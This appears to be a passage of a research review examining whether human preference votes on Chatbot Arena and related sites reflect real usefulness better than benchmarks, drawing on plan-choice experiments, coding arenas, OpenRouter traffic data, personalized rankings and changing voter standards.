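Suppose the benchmark correlates at 0.80 with the outcome and at 0.75 with the votes. The votes would correlate with the outcome at 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 even if they added no information about it beyond the benchmark. If the votes actually correlate with the outcome at 0.80, their partial correlation, controlling for the benchmark, is 0.50, and votes and benchmark together predict the outcome better than either does alone. Researchers would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of that size.

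The teamwork test by Wu, Pappu and colleagues is only a rough test of usefulness, because code checks the outcome and nobody asked whether a person found the result useful. The Artificial Analysis index predicted models' scores on the test better than Arena ratings did, and 17 models are too few to show that the votes added anything.

Professional tasks would make a stronger test. GDPWorks includes work experts did alone and work they did with AI, along with the time each took, so researchers could measure how much a model helps. They would have to use a benchmark index without similar office tasks, or the comparison would unfairly favor the benchmark.

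Arena's ranking on expert-level prompts can't show whether votes capture usefulness that benchmarks miss, because it is also based on votes. Arena's Agent board is closer to an outcome measure, since it uses signals such as retries.

### Do people choose what helps them?

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, compared people's choices between plans with their later success at solving questions. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions, without giving away the answers. The 126 participants said which plan they thought would help them more. They then received one of the two plans at random and had three minutes to solve the question, with a calculator for mathematics or a web search for trivia.

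The researchers recorded whether each person's first answer was right and how long it took. They combined the two measures using item response theory, which estimates a skill for each person and a difficulty for each question and plan. This keeps a plan from looking good just because able people happened to receive it. The table shows how often each method picked the plan that helped people more, with ties counted as half:

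| Method of choosing a plan | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of participants' votes | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's judgment | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's own success with the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models (models trained to predict preferences) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Over all 300 pairs, people's votes scored 54% (95% confidence interval about 48% to 59%), where guessing at random would score 50%. GPT-4o's own success with the plans, the method most like a benchmark, scored 60% (about 54% to 66%). The benchmark-like measure therefore predicted slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

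Noise lowers all these figures. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the plan that did better in the experiment was sometimes not the more helpful one. If 80% of people would succeed with one plan and 60% with the other, the better plan would come out ahead only about 80% of the time with seven attempts each, so even a perfect judge would score about 80%.

People did about equally well whether they received the plan they had chosen or the one they had rejected, so differences in taste don't explain the poor result.

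Part of the difficulty was that some faults appear only in use. One question was where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team, originated. Participants preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer. Similarly, an Arena voter may prefer a recipe that reads well but makes a bad cake.

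Participants also tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. Fewer steps did help in trivia, but in mathematics the number of steps had almost no relation to which plan helped more.

Answer keys would miss some of the same problems. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and by GPT-4o, and found that most failed at a correct step that the solver carried out badly. A test that checked only whether a plan was correct would have passed many of these plans.

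The experiment shows that the answer people find more promising is not always the one that helps them more. It does not show how well votes rank models, because both plans in a pair apparently came from the same model and neither contained the answer, whereas an Arena voter usually sees a complete answer from each of two models.

### Programmers' choices and programmers' work

Votes have a clearer advantage in *Copilot Arena*, where 1,642 developers chose between two suggestions while writing their own code, and the suggestion they accepted went into the project. Their choices agreed much better with Arena's coding ratings than with static coding benchmarks, and Chi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 even with Arena's overall ratings. The benchmarks tended to rank small models, such as GPT-4o mini, higher than the developers did.

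Votes do better here than in the other comparisons, but this one covers at most ten models. The developers also chose between two answers, as Arena's voters do, so both groups could share a preference for code that merely looks good.

An older experiment, *The RealHumanEval* (2024), suggests that such preferences can be a poor guide to results. In it, 243 people programmed with help from models in four groups, from the small CodeLlama-7b to GPT-4o. The participants preferred the models they thought were more helpful, but did not necessarily perform better with them. Benchmarks were also an imperfect guide, since a larger lead in scores did not bring a proportionally larger gain in productivity.

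The kind of task can affect a ranking as much as the use of votes does. The vote-based ranking in *BigCodeArena* had a correlation of only 0.50 with WebDev Arena, a preference ranking for web development. Using only *BigCodeArena*'s votes on web programming raised the correlation to 0.68. Part of any gap between votes and a coding benchmark may therefore disappear if both cover the same tasks.

### Why traffic is a weak measure

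Continued use may indicate usefulness, because people have little reason to keep using a model that doesn't help. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens popular models process. The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), an automated analysis, found no clear relation between these token counts and the Artificial Analysis index across 26 models (ρ = −0.13). It did not include Arena ratings, so it can't show whether votes predict token counts better than the index does.

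Price makes these numbers hard to interpret because the analysis covers only models that reached OpenRouter's daily top 50. A weak model is likely to reach the top 50 only if it is cheap or free, while a strong one can reach it at a high price. Leaving out weak models that few people use can therefore hide a real link between ability and use.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's data, found that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This figure comes from comparing different models, and cheaper models are often less capable, which would make price seem to matter less than it does. To isolate the effect of price, researchers would have to change the price of one model or compare models of equal quality.

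Habits and default settings also affect traffic. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month, and the median application sent all its tokens to one. A developer may keep a model simply because switching takes work. Every request from the application's users then counts for that model, although they never chose it.

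Token counts also depend on how many tokens a model uses per task, not only on how many tasks it completes. A model that reasons for 5,000 tokens before answering generates more traffic than one that solves the same problem in 500. A better measure would be how often people return to a model after trying several at the same price, with none set as the default.

### Experts and ordinary voters

Experts might recognise useful answers more reliably than the public. Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of the battles in *Search Arena*. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voters in 68% of cases, compared with 50% for random choices. With about 100 judgments, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 59% to 77%.

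This sounds like substantial disagreement, but it is compatible with both groups ranking the models identically. Suppose that experts and users each prefer the better model in 80% of battles, and that their exceptions are unrelated. They will agree when both pick the better model or both pick the worse one:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Comparing the two groups' full rankings would require many more expert judgments. It would also have to account for experts misjudging what was useful, because only the user knows why they asked. For example, an expert may prefer a thorough guide to a city's restaurants when the user wanted a quick suggestion.

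Experts would have an advantage where quality takes time to check. Voters favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (Bradley–Terry weight 0.273) helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim (0.285). These weights come from about 800 conversations in which a language model checked the citations, so they are less certain than the vote counts. They suggest that many voters took citations as a sign of reliability without opening them.

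### Is one ranking enough?

Even a perfect measure of average usefulness could rank models wrongly for a particular person. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) computed separate rankings of up to 20 models for 115 Arena users, each with at least 25 votes. On average, a user's Bradley–Terry ranking had a correlation of only ρ = 0.04 with the overall ranking. The paper concludes that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

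The same votes gave a very different result with the older Elo method. The average ρ was 0.43, and ρ was below 0.5 for 80 of the 115 users. Each user's Elo ratings start at the same value for every model and use only that user's votes, so the agreement with the overall ranking must come from the votes themselves. This contradicts Gârbacea and colleagues, who suggest that Elo smooths each person's ranking toward the overall one.

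The Bradley–Terry figure is probably low because each user supplied too little data for the method. Users submitted an average of 59 questions, which gives each of 20 models about six battles. If a model wins all its battles with one user, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit has no finite rating for it, and its rank depends on how the software handles that case. A model with an 80% chance of winning each battle would win all six about 26% of the time. Elo ratings stay finite because a single vote can move a rating by at most 32 points.

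Few votes would lower the correlation even with a better method. With 59 votes, each model's rating would have a standard error of about 140 points at best. Suppose that the models' real ratings have a standard deviation of 120 points and that a user has exactly the same tastes as everyone else. The reliability of that user's ratings is:

120² / (120² + 140²) = 0.42

The expected correlation with the overall ranking is the square root of this, or about 0.65. For a user with 30 votes, it is about 0.52. Sampling noise could therefore explain most of the gap between 1 and the Elo figure of 0.43. Real differences between users may explain the rest, but the figure of 0.04 is not good evidence of such differences.

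The paper's confidence intervals don't resolve this problem, because Gârbacea and colleagues resampled the 115 users. That shows how precisely they know the average correlation, but not how much error each user's ranking contains. They could measure that error by splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the rankings from each half. If the two rankings hardly agree with each other, neither can be expected to agree with the overall ranking.

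The researchers also predicted each user's ratings of the models from the user's topics and writing style. For Elo ratings, the error on 18 held-out users was 35% lower than when predicting the average ratings for everyone. This suggests some real differences in preference between users, but the researchers chose the prediction model's settings using the same 18 users, so the 35% figure is probably too high.

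Other studies also point to real differences between people. In *Personality Matters* (2025), participants took a personality test and then worked with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The group the test calls Rationals rated GPT-4 up to 1.5 points higher for data analysis. Rationals mostly judged whether the model completed the task precisely, while Idealists paid more attention to whether they felt understood.

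Researchers can adapt either votes or benchmarks to particular users, so these differences don't favour votes. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a way to rewrite benchmark prompts to suit a user's needs and manner. With the rewritten prompts, a different model came out ahead on several measures besides correctness. Jung and colleagues built a tool that recalculates Arena's ranking when a user gives some kinds of questions more weight. Someone who mainly needs help with legal documents could then ignore most of the votes on game programming.

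### Have voters' standards changed?

Chen and colleagues used Arena's log to test whether people judge the same models more harshly over time. They selected 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that had not changed, either because the developer had frozen the version or the weights were public. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

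Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise. Adjusting for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length still left it at 1.57 points per month, and it was 1.30 for easy English questions. A changing group of voters doesn't fully explain it either, because votes from the same network address became harsher too. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

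The data can't show whether voters expected more or read more carefully. Several people can also share an address, and the log ends in August 2024, so it can't be used to judge voters' standards in 2026.

Voters' choices between the two answers were more stable. The stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change during 2024, within a margin of error of about two points. It had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were far fewer votes and models. The rise in "both are bad" votes appeared in pairs involving 17 of the 18 models that the researchers examined individually. A trend that affects nearly all models can't explain why a particular model ranks higher on a benchmark than with voters on the same date.

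Fixed tests are better suited to comparing models across years, because their standard stays the same while voters' standards change. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of models on Arena rose by 245 points. A typical model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the beginning. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Judged by that share alone, models would seem not to have improved, while a fixed test of the same skills would show large gains.

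Rising standards can also shrink the gaps between ratings, because Arena's main board counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two thirds of the decisive votes. If 70% of votes are decisive, it scores 0.70 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.617, which corresponds to a lead of 83 points. If only 56% are decisive, the lead falls to 66 points, although neither model has changed. If only decisive votes counted, the lead would stay at about 120 points. During 2024, the share of decisive votes within the same pairs fell by about as much as in this example.

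Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models on the site as a reference. When they estimated the monthly rise from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They would publish both the raw and corrected figures, because people's needs may really have grown. A model that was good enough for short emails in 2023 may be less useful to someone who now wants it to write a whole report, even if its score on a fixed test hasn't changed.
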